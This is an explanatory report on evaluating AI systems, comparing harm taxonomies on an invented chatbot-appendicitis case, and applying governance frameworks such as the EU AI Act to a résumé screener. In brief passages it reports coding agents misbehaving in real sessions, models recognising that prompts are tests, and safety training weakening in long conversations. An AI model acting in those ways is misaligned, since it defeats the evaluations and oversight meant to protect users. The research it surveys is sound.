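Holmes and colleagues propose that an organisation work out what matters in its own setting before it picks any test, a process they call context specification. It starts with interviews and workshops with the people who will use the system, be accountable for it or live with its effects. The team then turns these people's worries into things that someone can observe. It writes a "context brief" that describes the workflow, the decisions that depend on the evaluation, and the assumed path from the system's behaviour to an outcome. The brief also records, for each question, whether the model's outputs are enough to answer it or someone has to watch the system in use.

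One example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants a tool to rank applicants for controller jobs. One worry is that staff will rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills. The vendor's accuracy figures don't measure that risk. An evaluator who has written down this worry could include a few deliberately wrong rankings in a pilot and count how many the recruiters correct.

The brief mainly helps the operator learn which of its questions no test before release can answer. Preparing it mostly takes staff time, because language models can summarise policies and logs, but time pressure and informal workarounds usually come to light only when someone talks to the staff. The brief is only a plan, and it describes one workplace at one time. It won't cover a later vendor update unless someone revises it, and a developer with thousands of customers cannot write a brief for each.

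### Declaring what the test covers

The contextual method of Hollek and colleagues goes further towards an actual test. It uses a weighted list of criteria, and experts also write down in advance who will use the system and what is out of scope. After the test, the evaluator reports coverage (the weighted share of the list that was tested) separately from performance (how the system did on the criteria tested).

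Suppose a measles chatbot is judged on three criteria with weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the heaviest is that it must ask about vaccination status. If an evaluator tests only the two lighter criteria and the chatbot passes both, the evaluator has to report 40% coverage next to the perfect pass rate. A single combined score could easily hide that nobody tested for the most dangerous failure.

Because the criteria and weights stay fixed, an evaluator can rerun the assessment after every update and compare the results. The method therefore works well for systems that change after the first test, provided that someone pays for the reruns. The first run is expensive because subject experts, testers and the organisation that deploys the system all have to approve the plan, but later evaluations can reuse much of their work.

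The method leaves out what people do with the answers. In the measles example, one of the written assumptions is that it is unclear whether users will follow the advice. A chatbot could meet every criterion even if half its users ignored its advice about masks. The method also doesn't stop a model from recognising that the prompts are a test.

### Randomised trials with real users

A randomised controlled trial measures what people do with an AI system. Researchers assign participants by chance to work with or without the system and compare the outcomes. Since only chance decides who gets the system, a difference too large for chance to explain is an effect of having access to it. That effect includes the consequences of participants over-trusting the system or misreading its output.

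*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the practice of medicine and other fields into 33 guidelines. One of them sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, and this makes trials large. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of mistakes in the two groups, z₁ is 2.81 for a significance level of 0.005, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If people make a serious mistake 10% of the time without a chatbot and 15% with it, the trial needs about 1,160 people in each group, compared with about 680 at the usual significance level of 0.05. If the chatbot raises the rate of a rarer mistake from 0.1% to 0.2%, the trial needs about 40,000 people in each group.

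A trial needs even more participants when some people don't follow their instructions. Suppose 30% of the group told not to use a chatbot use one anyway, and 20% of the group told to use one never do. The measured difference falls to half of the true effect, and the trial needs roughly four times as many people. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more common, because it is harder to find people who will go without it.

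Another guideline is that researchers should use the same version of the model throughout a trial, since an update halfway through would mix two treatments. The result then applies to a version that the company may have replaced before the researchers publish. Participants often differ from the eventual users and do short, artificial tasks. A trial can therefore provide very good evidence about one version, one task and one group of people, but almost none about later updates, other products or slow feedback.

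### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a system to a few users, watch what happens and then widen access. This brings real users, real tools and the finished product together, which no test before release does. It works well for fairly common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of each of two kinds of misbehaviour in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At that rate, a developer who reads 150 sessions has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe case of a given kind.

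Companies often release systems in stages to limit misuse, but they learn less about accidents this way. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In November 2026 it released one underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone, and organisations doing security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This is a reasonable way to keep a dangerous tool from criminals. But security professionals are a poor sample of the public, so companies learn little from them about how a lonely teenager or a busy nurse will use the system.

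Staged release takes time and requires staff to monitor use, which means reading what users write. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Staged release also misses harms that take longer to appear than the stage lasts, and products that other companies build afterwards. It depends on the developer being able to return to an earlier stage, which is impossible after publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) because anyone can then copy and run them.

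### The evidence dilemma

Real use provides evidence of a harm only after someone has suffered it, which tests before release avoid. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs at a rate p, a developer needs about 3/p conversations, which will produce an expected three harms, however small p is. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, the developer needs ten times as many conversations, and the expected number of harms rises to 30. A shop can accept this when the harm is a wrong refund, since it can repay the customers, but a hospital cannot when the harm is a fatal dose.

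Tests before release are worth running despite their faults. A developer that knows how its last model failed can check the next one for the same failure with little effort, before any user is exposed. Williams and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own method, but they still call traditional tests crucial for rare and severe failures. Their example is a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it, but at 1.2 billion conversations a week, it would happen about 120 times. A red team looking for that failure has a much better chance of finding it before release.

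Policymakers face the same choice on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may produce useless or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Waiting is harder to defend when the technology changes faster than the evidence arrives. Even a developer's own judgement can shift within months. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", a change its August 2026 Risk Report attributes to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

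The dilemma is mildest for harms that appear quickly and can be put right, because a small first release will reveal them while the damage is still tolerable. It is worst for harms that are severe, slow or irreversible, because evidence from use comes too late to protect the first victims. For these harms, decision-makers have to rely mainly on tests that some models can detect.

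## What do harm taxonomies contain, and how do they differ?

An assessor has to think of a harm before testing for it. A harm taxonomy, an ordered list of defined types of harm, can help. People also use taxonomies to sort harms that have already occurred. Dozens of these lists now exist, and the same event can fall under very different categories in different lists.

An invented case illustrates the differences. A man with stomach pain describes his symptoms to a chatbot on his health insurer's website, and the chatbot advises him to wait until morning. His appendix bursts during the night. He spends nine days in hospital instead of the two he would have needed after an earlier operation.

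### Where the categories come from

Some lists start from moral theory. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, built HARM66+, a list of more than 66 harms, and compared it with eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. For each of the list's eleven categories, they asked whether removing it would make some moral concern impossible to express, and they concluded that all eleven were necessary. This approach can cover harms that nobody has suffered yet, and they also tried the list on the harms in 16 works of science fiction.

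The statistical support for HARM66+ is weak, though. Khan and Prithula scored how directly each theory condemns each category and report strong or moderate consensus on all eleven. But their significance test only checks whether the average score is above zero, and all 121 scores are, so a significant result was almost guaranteed. Moral theory also doesn't show which harms are common.

Other lists condense what researchers have already written. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mainly from computing research. Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which became two of their five categories, so the result partly reflects what they searched for. They acknowledge that their sources omit the work of community campaigners and mostly share a Eurocentric view. Slattery,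 Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 74 existing lists. The collection is broad, but it inherits the gaps in its sources. Only 7% of those lists mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how an expert group of more than 25 volunteers built a taxonomy for AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies. They drew on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and more than 1,500 recorded incidents. They then labelled 39 incidents over nine rounds and revised the definitions they disagreed on. Nobody outside the group had tested the first version, so it is unclear whether a journalist or a hospital manager would apply the labels the same way the group did.

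The charters influenced entries such as the loss of the right to due process. Law gives a list some authority, since people can take certain violations to court. But a list drawn only from law would omit harms that no law covers yet and would vary by country.

Lists built from incidents have the advantage of recording harms that really happened. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed a framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, after its staff labelled about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. That database relies mostly on news stories. More than 99% of its reports were in English, so it favours newsworthy harms and those in English-speaking countries.

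*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 incidents from the same database with the risks that researchers and developers write about. Researchers emphasised governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both researchers and developers gave them little attention. The risks developers described came from model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 14% of the 461,181 cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the default template.

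The 15% figure does not show that researchers worry about the wrong things, because a deepfake scam, which happens on a particular day, makes a better news story than a gradual loss of skills or jobs. Assessors will probably miss slow harms if they start only from incidents, and may overlook ordinary fraud if they start only from research.

### What the main lists contain

Shelby and colleagues divide harms into five types:

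- Representational harms reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups. For example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms deprive people in disadvantaged groups of opportunities or money, such as a job or a mortgage.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. In one study of speech recognition, the error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
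- Interpersonal harms affect relations between people, or a person's sense of self and control. The subtypes are loss of agency, violence that technology makes easier, diminished health and well-being, and violations of privacy.
- Societal harms include damage to public information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment.

The AIAAIC taxonomy divides harm into nine types, which contain 69 specific harms. The types are physical, psychological, reputational and environmental harm; loss of autonomy; financial and business harm; harm to human rights and civil liberties; societal and cultural harm; and political and economic harm. The group wanted the public to understand the list, and most of the headings are easier to interpret than a term like "allocative".

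HARM66+ first separates harms to individuals from harms to everything else. The individual side has six categories: physical or medical, psychological and cognitive, reputational or identity, social or relational, political or legal, and financial or occupational. The remaining five categories cover the environment, digital technology, physical infrastructure, the economy, and social and political life. Khan and Prithula designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but some entries look very similar. Fraud, job losses, and political oppression appear on both sides.

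Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists only five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy. For each, the company considers factors such as likelihood, scale, duration and how much the technology contributed. The five dimensions are easy to remember but give a tester few specific things to look for.

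The MIT AI Risk Repository, the collection by Slattery and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,725 risk entries from the 74 frameworks. These entries are not all distinct risks, because a risk that appears in 20 frameworks can be counted 20 times. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the total grew as the team added more frameworks, so it doesn't measure how dangerous AI has become.

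The team sorts these entries in two ways. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option. The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains in seven groups:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
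- human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on AI
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

### Whether the harm happened, and whether anyone can see it

CSET's framework is mainly a test of whether something counts as an AI harm. It requires four elements: an entity, such as a person or company; a harm that the entity suffered or could have suffered; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the last requirement with a driverless train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. Staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance, so the crash did not count as an AI harm even though the train used AI.

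In the framework, a "harm event" is harm that definitely occurred, and a "harm issue" is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. A near-miss is an issue in which harm was imminent. The hospital case is an event. If the man's wife had ignored the chatbot and driven him to hospital just in time, it would have been a near-miss. If a tester had got the same bad advice before launch, it would have been an issue.

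Abercrombie and colleagues make a simpler distinction. A harm is "actual" if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" if they suggest it is reasonably likely to occur. This makes labelling easier, but the label depends on what someone has published. If the man's family never spoke to a reporter, the repository might have no record of an actual harm. Assessors working before deployment deal almost entirely with potential harms, while the incident records they consult tend to contain harms somebody noticed.

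Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a lost salary, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as humiliation or a violation of privacy, is not directly observable, though it may have visible consequences. One event can involve both kinds. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, the debts of the accused families were tangible, and the system's unequal treatment of immigrants was intangible.

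The distinction between tangible and intangible harm matters for reliability, because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one of their cases, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this an inconvenience, and others would count the distress of the referee or the fans as harm. When CSET applied its framework to the AI Incident Database, it stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms, because the reports often lacked the necessary detail.

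Intangible harms can be more serious than tangible ones. Under CSET's rules, severe psychological suffering is intangible, while a scraped knee is tangible. An organisation that counts only tangible harms will have more consistent figures, but it may miss most of the harm a discriminatory system does to people.

### The hospital case on six lists

The table separates the man's burst appendix and long hospital stay from the bad advice that led to them.

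| List | Where the injury goes | Where the bad advice could go |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal: diminished health and well-being | Societal: information harms |
| Abercrombie and colleagues (AIAAIC) | Physical: personal health deterioration, marked "actual" | Societal and cultural: information degradation; psychological: over-reliance |
| Hoffmann and Frase (CSET) | Tangible event: harm to physical health or safety | Intangible: detrimental content |
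| Slattery and colleagues (MIT, domains) | No category of its own | False or misleading information; overreliance and unsafe use; lack of capability or robustness |
| Khan and Prithula (HARM66+) | Physical or medical: health and disease harm | Digital and technological: AI and automation harm |
| Anthropic | Physical impacts | No category of its own |

Five of the six lists have a category for the physical harm to the man. It is easy to find in four of them, but Shelby and colleagues put it among interpersonal harms, next to stalking and violations of privacy. Quality of service, where an assessor might reasonably look instead, covers only systems that work worse for certain groups, such as a chatbot that misunderstands people with a regional accent. It doesn't cover a chatbot that gives everyone equally bad advice.

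MIT's domain taxonomy is the exception because it has no category for physical injury. Its description of false information mentions that people who act on false beliefs can suffer physical harm. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives a medical emergency as an example under overreliance, which is probably the best-fitting category. But someone searching the seven domains for physical injuries would not find this case.

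Under the causal taxonomy, the harm also counts as unintentional and post-deployment. The cause is less clear, because the chatbot gave the advice but the man chose to follow it. One person might record the cause as "AI" and another as "other", which includes interactions between people and AI.

CSET's requirement of a direct link is the hardest to check. The burst appendix is an AI harm only if, without the chatbot, the man would have gone to hospital that evening instead of waiting until morning. Even then, only the rupture and the seven extra days can be attributed to the chatbot, because he needed an operation in any case. The other lists can be used to classify the case without deciding what he would have done. That makes them easier to use, but it also means that their totals may include harms that would have happened without AI.

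### Causes and hazards among the harms

In the hospital case, the cause is the chatbot's poor ability to recognise appendicitis. The hazard is that it gives reassuring but false advice to people who trust it. The harm is the burst appendix. The three MIT categories that could fit this case all describe steps before the harm.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Risk Repository*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, that they made two taxonomies because broad causes, such as diffusion of responsibility, did not match up with narrower entries, such as noisy training data. The domain taxonomy still mixes hazards with harms, as the 2026 paper states, and it also contains some causes. For example, competition between developers is a cause, lack of transparency is a hazard, and environmental harm is a harm.

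The other lists do this too, though less often. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately focus on harms rather than causes or risks, but they include over-reliance, which in this case causes the injury. CSET's "detrimental content" category treats misinformation as an intangible harm even if nobody believes it. The HARM66+ entry "AI and automation harm" names a technology instead of a kind of damage, so it would fit almost anything an AI system does wrong.

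Mixed lists make double counting easy. An insurer that logs the hospital case under false information, overreliance and lack of capability counts one patient three times. Mixed lists also make labels less reliable. When Rao and colleagues had an AI model sort the repository's risks into the seven domains, it matched the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that fitted more than one domain, so they were not clear errors. One risk's description mentioned false information, discrimination and privacy in a single sentence.

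Still, a tester needs to know the hazards, such as a chatbot's failure to tell people with symptoms of appendicitis to go to hospital. A list that included both hazards and harms, and marked which was which, would be more useful than a list of harms alone.

### Rewriting the list for each setting

The insurer can learn from a general taxonomy that physical harm is possible, but not that it should test for appendicitis. This is the main argument for writing a new list for each setting. People in different settings also disagree about what counts as harm. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that a vehicle repair depot might treat lost time as a tangible harm, which would make little sense for many other organisations. Their framework lets whoever adapts it define the harm categories, and even AI itself.

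Children are a good example because most safety tests assume that users are adults. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) drew an initial set of categories from five guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations, Common Sense Media and the Safe AI for Children Alliance. Kong then searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for words such as "child" and "teens", found about 250 incidents, and kept the 90 relevant ones.

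The resulting taxonomy has six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. Most of the 90 incidents fitted categories already in the guides, which Kong attributes to how extreme the incidents people report are.

They were more useful for writing tests. Kong used a language model to write five harmful requests for each of 13 education incidents in which someone had interacted with an AI system. Most of these 65 requests were about cheating, and others were about inaccurate knowledge, a lack of critical thinking or academic stress. Kong mixed them with 65 harmless requests and gave them to three versions of Llama Guard, a model that filters unsafe prompts. The filters caught only 48–51% of the harmful requests. All three accepted a request for the answers to science questions before an exam.

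The test is small, so a result of 50% on its 65 requests has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or about 27 if the filters treated all five requests from an incident alike. It is also debatable whether the filters failed, because their developers trained them on a general list of safety risks, and a request for help with cheating is not dangerous in the way a request for help with a weapon is. Kong acknowledges that the definition of unsafe content remains vague and wants teachers to help write it. But this ambiguity supports the case for local lists, since a school would want to know that a general safety filter lets half of these requests through.

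None of the six categories in Kong's local list is about physical injury, the one harm on which most of the general lists agree. Suppose the man's 15-year-old daughter gets the same advice about her own stomach pain, and her appendix bursts. Someone might file the injury under harmful content, or under education because the advice was inaccurate, but neither fits well. Kong's list does draw attention to children's schooling and relationships, which tend to be overlooked among the dozens of other entries in general lists.

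### What local lists cost

The main drawback of local lists is that their records are hard to compare. If an insurer records the father's case as physical harm and a children's charity records the daughter's as harmful content, a count of physical harms will leave out the daughter's case. A regulator could then miss that one chatbot is telling people with appendicitis to go back to bed.

Hoffmann and Frase note that two general lists, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both show a steep rise in incidents but have substantially different totals, probably because they define AI harm differently and collect data in different ways. Even a single taxonomy can become inconsistent as people revise it. In the 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The two numbers are swapped on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, so an analyst who merged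 records by number would count scams as cyberattacks.

The best compromise seems to be a shared set of broad categories with local detail underneath. Shelby and colleagues recommend nested levels because policy staff may need a broad term where an engineer needs one specific enough to test. The insurer could add "delayed emergency care" under physical harm, test for it by name, and still report the broader category to a regulator. A children's list could have the same entry. CSET's version requires each organisation to document which parts of the framework it kept, dropped or redefined, so that others can tell which figures are comparable.

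Small organisations may not have the staff to maintain those records. Shared categories also work much better for hospital stays than for humiliation or loss of trust. Two organisations can both report "psychological harm" and mean quite different things.

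## How is a type of harm turned into a governance decision?

A taxonomy names harms, such as "loss of a job opportunity". Before anyone can act on a harm, a framework has to settle its governance dimensions: which systems to check for it, who checks them and what happens after a bad result.

There is no agreed list of governance dimensions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses six ideas from political theory, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct a system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares governments on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a country's policies cover serious risks and protect affected people, and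 whether its institutions can carry out those policies. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts frameworks by what they protect, who manages the risks, with which tools, and at what point in the system.

These lists differ partly because they have different purposes. For a decision about one harm in one system, seven questions cover most of the ground:

- Scope: which systems does the rule cover?
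- Responsibility: who has to act?
- Stage: when does the check take place?
- Evidence: what counts as an answer?
- Threshold: which result changes the decision?
- Response: what happens then?
- Redress: what can injured people do?

### A résumé screener

Suppose a company wants to use software that reads résumés and decides which applicants a recruiter will see. In a trial on 700 old applications, the software selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%). The harm in question is women losing the chance of a job because of their sex.

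The ratio of the two rates is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73, which is below the 80% rule of thumb from the loan example. US agencies adopted this rule, known as the four-fifths rule, in 1978. The appropriate response depends on the company's answers to the seven questions.

The rule's scope is easy to get wrong. If the company's rule covers only "fully automated decisions", it doesn't apply to the screener, since a recruiter makes the final choice. But the recruiter never sees the 514 people the software turned down, so their rejections were automated. The company also has to choose which groups to compare. A ratio for all women might not show much worse treatment of women over 50.

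Responsibility is split between the vendor, which trained the model, and the company, which wrote the job description and set the cut-off score. Either one's choices could have caused the gap, and unless someone is assigned to find out, each can reasonably blame the other.

Because the trial took place before launch, it protects applicants from a fault that shows up in old applications. The applicants and the model will change, so the company might repeat the check every quarter and after every update.

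The ratio of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.95, calculated with the same formula as for the loan ratio. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between men and women, but the trial has not established that the true ratio is below 0.80. At the same selection rates, the company would need about 6,300 applications, nine times as many as in the trial, to bring the whole interval below 0.80.

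To learn how many women the software wrongly rejected, the company needs people to grade a sample of the rejected résumés without knowing the applicant's sex or the software's score. More applications would not show this. The ratio is 0.73 if exactly 66 of the 300 women were qualified and the software picked all of them. It is also 0.73 if 90 were qualified and the software picked only 40 of those, along with 26 who were not, and so rejected 50 qualified women.

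The choice of threshold can reverse the decision on the same data:

| Rule | Result in the trial | If the software had selected six more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the ratio is below 0.80 | Delay | Launch |
| Delay if the whole interval is below 0.80 | Launch | Launch |
| Delay if the whole interval is below 1.00 | Delay | Launch |

All three rules are defensible, which is a good reason to pick one before seeing the results. Otherwise, a manager keen to launch could see the results first, then choose the second rule and truthfully describe it as statistically careful.

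When a threshold is crossed, the company still has to choose a response. It could delay the launch, ask the vendor to retrain the model, or use the software only to sort résumés and have people read all of them. It could also lower the cut-off score for women until 24 more got through, which would equalise the rates, but treating applicants differently by sex may itself be unlawful.

The ratio helps least with redress. A rejected woman probably doesn't know about the ratio, or even that software rejected her. The ratio doesn't identify anyone, so none of the 234 rejected women can use it to show that she was wronged. The company could tell applicants about the software and let them ask for a person to review their résumé.

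### How the EU AI Act answers for the same screener

The AI Act clearly covers CV screening. Its list of high-risk uses, *Annex III*, includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications", and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission's draft guidelines mention CV screening by name. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement alone does not change the classification, so giving a recruiter the final say is not enough to exempt a system. The Act has exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, but the European Commission says, as an example, that they do not apply to a system that evaluates candidates and directly influences which of them employers see.

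The larger gap in scope involves systems sold before the rules start. The high-risk rules for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027. According to the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's page, they will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore buy a screener in November 2027 and use it for years outside these rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

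Most of the responsibility falls on the vendor, which the Act calls the "provider". As with credit scoring, the vendor checks its own system, though the Commission can change this later, according to the European Commission's page on conformity assessment. A company that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screener can become the provider itself. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the terms of use might be enough to specify this.

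Article 27, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, requires employers to assess harm through a fundamental rights impact assessment if they are public bodies or private firms that provide public services. It does not require this of an ordinary private employer that uses the same software on the same kinds of applicants.

The 2026 amendments let those who do have this duty reuse parts of the data protection assessment they already prepare under privacy law. This saves work, but *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights campaigners, warns that it could narrow the required assessment to data protection. The concern seems reasonable for the screener, since a company can store every résumé securely and still reject too many women.

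The European Commission's *Article 9* is the key text on stage, evidence and threshold. It requires the vendor to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system before putting it on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This requirement is unusually good because it stops a vendor from choosing the metrics and thresholds after seeing the results.

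However, the vendor still chooses the metrics and the numbers. It could set a minimum ratio of 0.80 or 0.70, or pick a different measure of bias. Article 9 also requires that the risk left over after all safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", without stating how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards may eventually narrow these choices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement both to the wait for these standards and to member states' delays in setting up the bodies that will supervise and examine systems.

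Article 9 also limits the risks the vendor must consider to those it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor can warn recruiters not to rely too heavily on the scores, but if they are too busy to follow the warning, the employer is largely responsible for the remaining problem.

The amended Act makes it easier to collect evidence of some kinds of bias. To find out whether a screener disadvantages an ethnic group, a tester needs to know applicants' ethnicity. Privacy law treats ethnicity, but not sex, as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a lets both vendors and employers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article states that it does not oblige employers to look for bias.

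Under Article 9, a vendor that finds a problem should first remove or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and give the employer information and, where appropriate, training. A national authority would normally enforce this. If one company makes both the screener and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office does so instead, and can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines.

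If the employer rejects a woman based on the software's output, the European Commission's *Article 86* gives her the right to ask the employer for a clear explanation. This right applies to decisions that significantly affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An explanation may help her bring a discrimination claim, but it doesn't entitle her to an interview or compensation.

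An equality body could help her by obtaining the vendor's test records. Under the amended Act, it must request them through the authority that supervises the market, which must get them from the vendor if necessary. EDRi counts this access among the safeguards that the amendments weakened or complicated.

### Frameworks that companies adopt by choice

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is the best-known general framework in the United States and remains voluntary, as Prabhakar and colleagues confirm. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the screener, the company would assign responsibility, describe the setting and the people affected, measure the gap between men and women, and decide what to do about it. NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. It permits accepting the risk, so a company could follow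 the whole process and still launch the screener with a ratio of 0.73.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including harmful bias, and suggests just over 200 actions. This makes it much more specific than the framework about what to look for and what evidence to collect. Organisations still choose the level of risk at which they should act.

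In a frontier safety framework, a developer describes how it will manage risks as it builds more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and would not cover a résumé screener. They typically consist of if-then commitments.

They have sometimes changed what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. The screener's company could adopt the same burden of proof and launch only if the whole interval lay above 0.80. Even if the software selected exactly 30% of both groups in the trial, the interval would start at 0.796, and the company would have to delay the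 launch and collect more data. Such a delay is easier to justify for a model that might help someone develop a biological weapon than for a hiring tool.

Anthropic has a separate framework for the wider range of harms, built on the five dimensions already described. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls it a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system. Staff consider the likelihood and scale of misuse when they write policies and decide how to enforce them. The earlier description adds other factors, such as how feasible it is to reduce the harm. Anthropic lists responses that range from modifying prompts to blocking accounts.

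Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods and added the option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. This response looks sensible, but without a published threshold, an outsider can't tell how much additional spam would have delayed the launch.

The table compares how the four approaches answer the seven questions.

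| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | NIST framework | Frontier safety frameworks | Anthropic's harm framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed uses and products | Any AI system | A developer's most capable models | Claude |
| Responsibility | Mostly the provider | Whoever adopts it | The developer | Anthropic's own staff |
| Stage | Before sale and throughout use | The system's whole life | Development and release | Before and after launch |
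| Evidence | Tests on metrics chosen in advance | Suggested measurements | Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests, red teams, monitoring |
| Threshold | "Acceptable" remaining risk | Left to the adopter | Abilities, mostly described in words | None published |
| Response | Remove, reduce or disclose the risk | Adopter's choice, including acceptance | More safeguards, or delay | Changed prompts to blocked accounts |
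| Redress | Explanation of a decision | Suggests a way to appeal | Rarely addressed | None described |

### Thresholds are the vaguest part

All four approaches specify who is responsible and when the check happens, but none fixes a level of risk at which a release must stop. The AI Act comes closest by making vendors set thresholds in advance. Frontier safety frameworks seldom define acceptable risk as a number, such as a yearly probability of a catastrophe. They usually describe an ability instead, and a phrase like "meaningful help" leaves room for argument about whether a model has that ability. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks".

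Lawmakers do use numbers to decide which models a law covers. According to Schwab and colleagues, California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers can count operations fairly easily, but the count measures the size of the training run, and a model below the threshold can still be dangerous.

There are reasonable arguments for stating the threshold in words rather than numbers, particularly for catastrophes. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a figure like "one in a million per year" would mostly be opinion. A poor number can also be worse than none if people stop thinking once they have it. These arguments are much weaker for hiring, where a company can count thousands of decisions. Even for catastrophes, a developer can state in advance which test score will lead to which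 action, without claiming to know the probability of disaster.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay raises a deeper objection to if-then rules, which start from something a model can do and reason forward to a harm. It argues that good governance should start from the harm and reason back. Its example is rules that aim to stop a chatbot from producing certain content. People have reported that chatbots harmed their mental health, and long conversations, which developers did not fully anticipate, can weaken a model's safety training.

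The screener has a similar weakness. Suppose the vendor adjusts the software until it selects 30% of women, and the ratio becomes 1.00. If the recruiters then reject all 24 additional women, the measured hazard is gone, but no more women get interviews than before. A threshold on the share of qualified women who are interviewed would reflect the harm more directly, but it would be harder to check before launch because that share depends on what recruiters do.

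### Which governments require an evaluation

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026, counting the European Union as one. None is home to a developer of the most capable models, which excludes the United States and China. The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI and also recorded where there were none.

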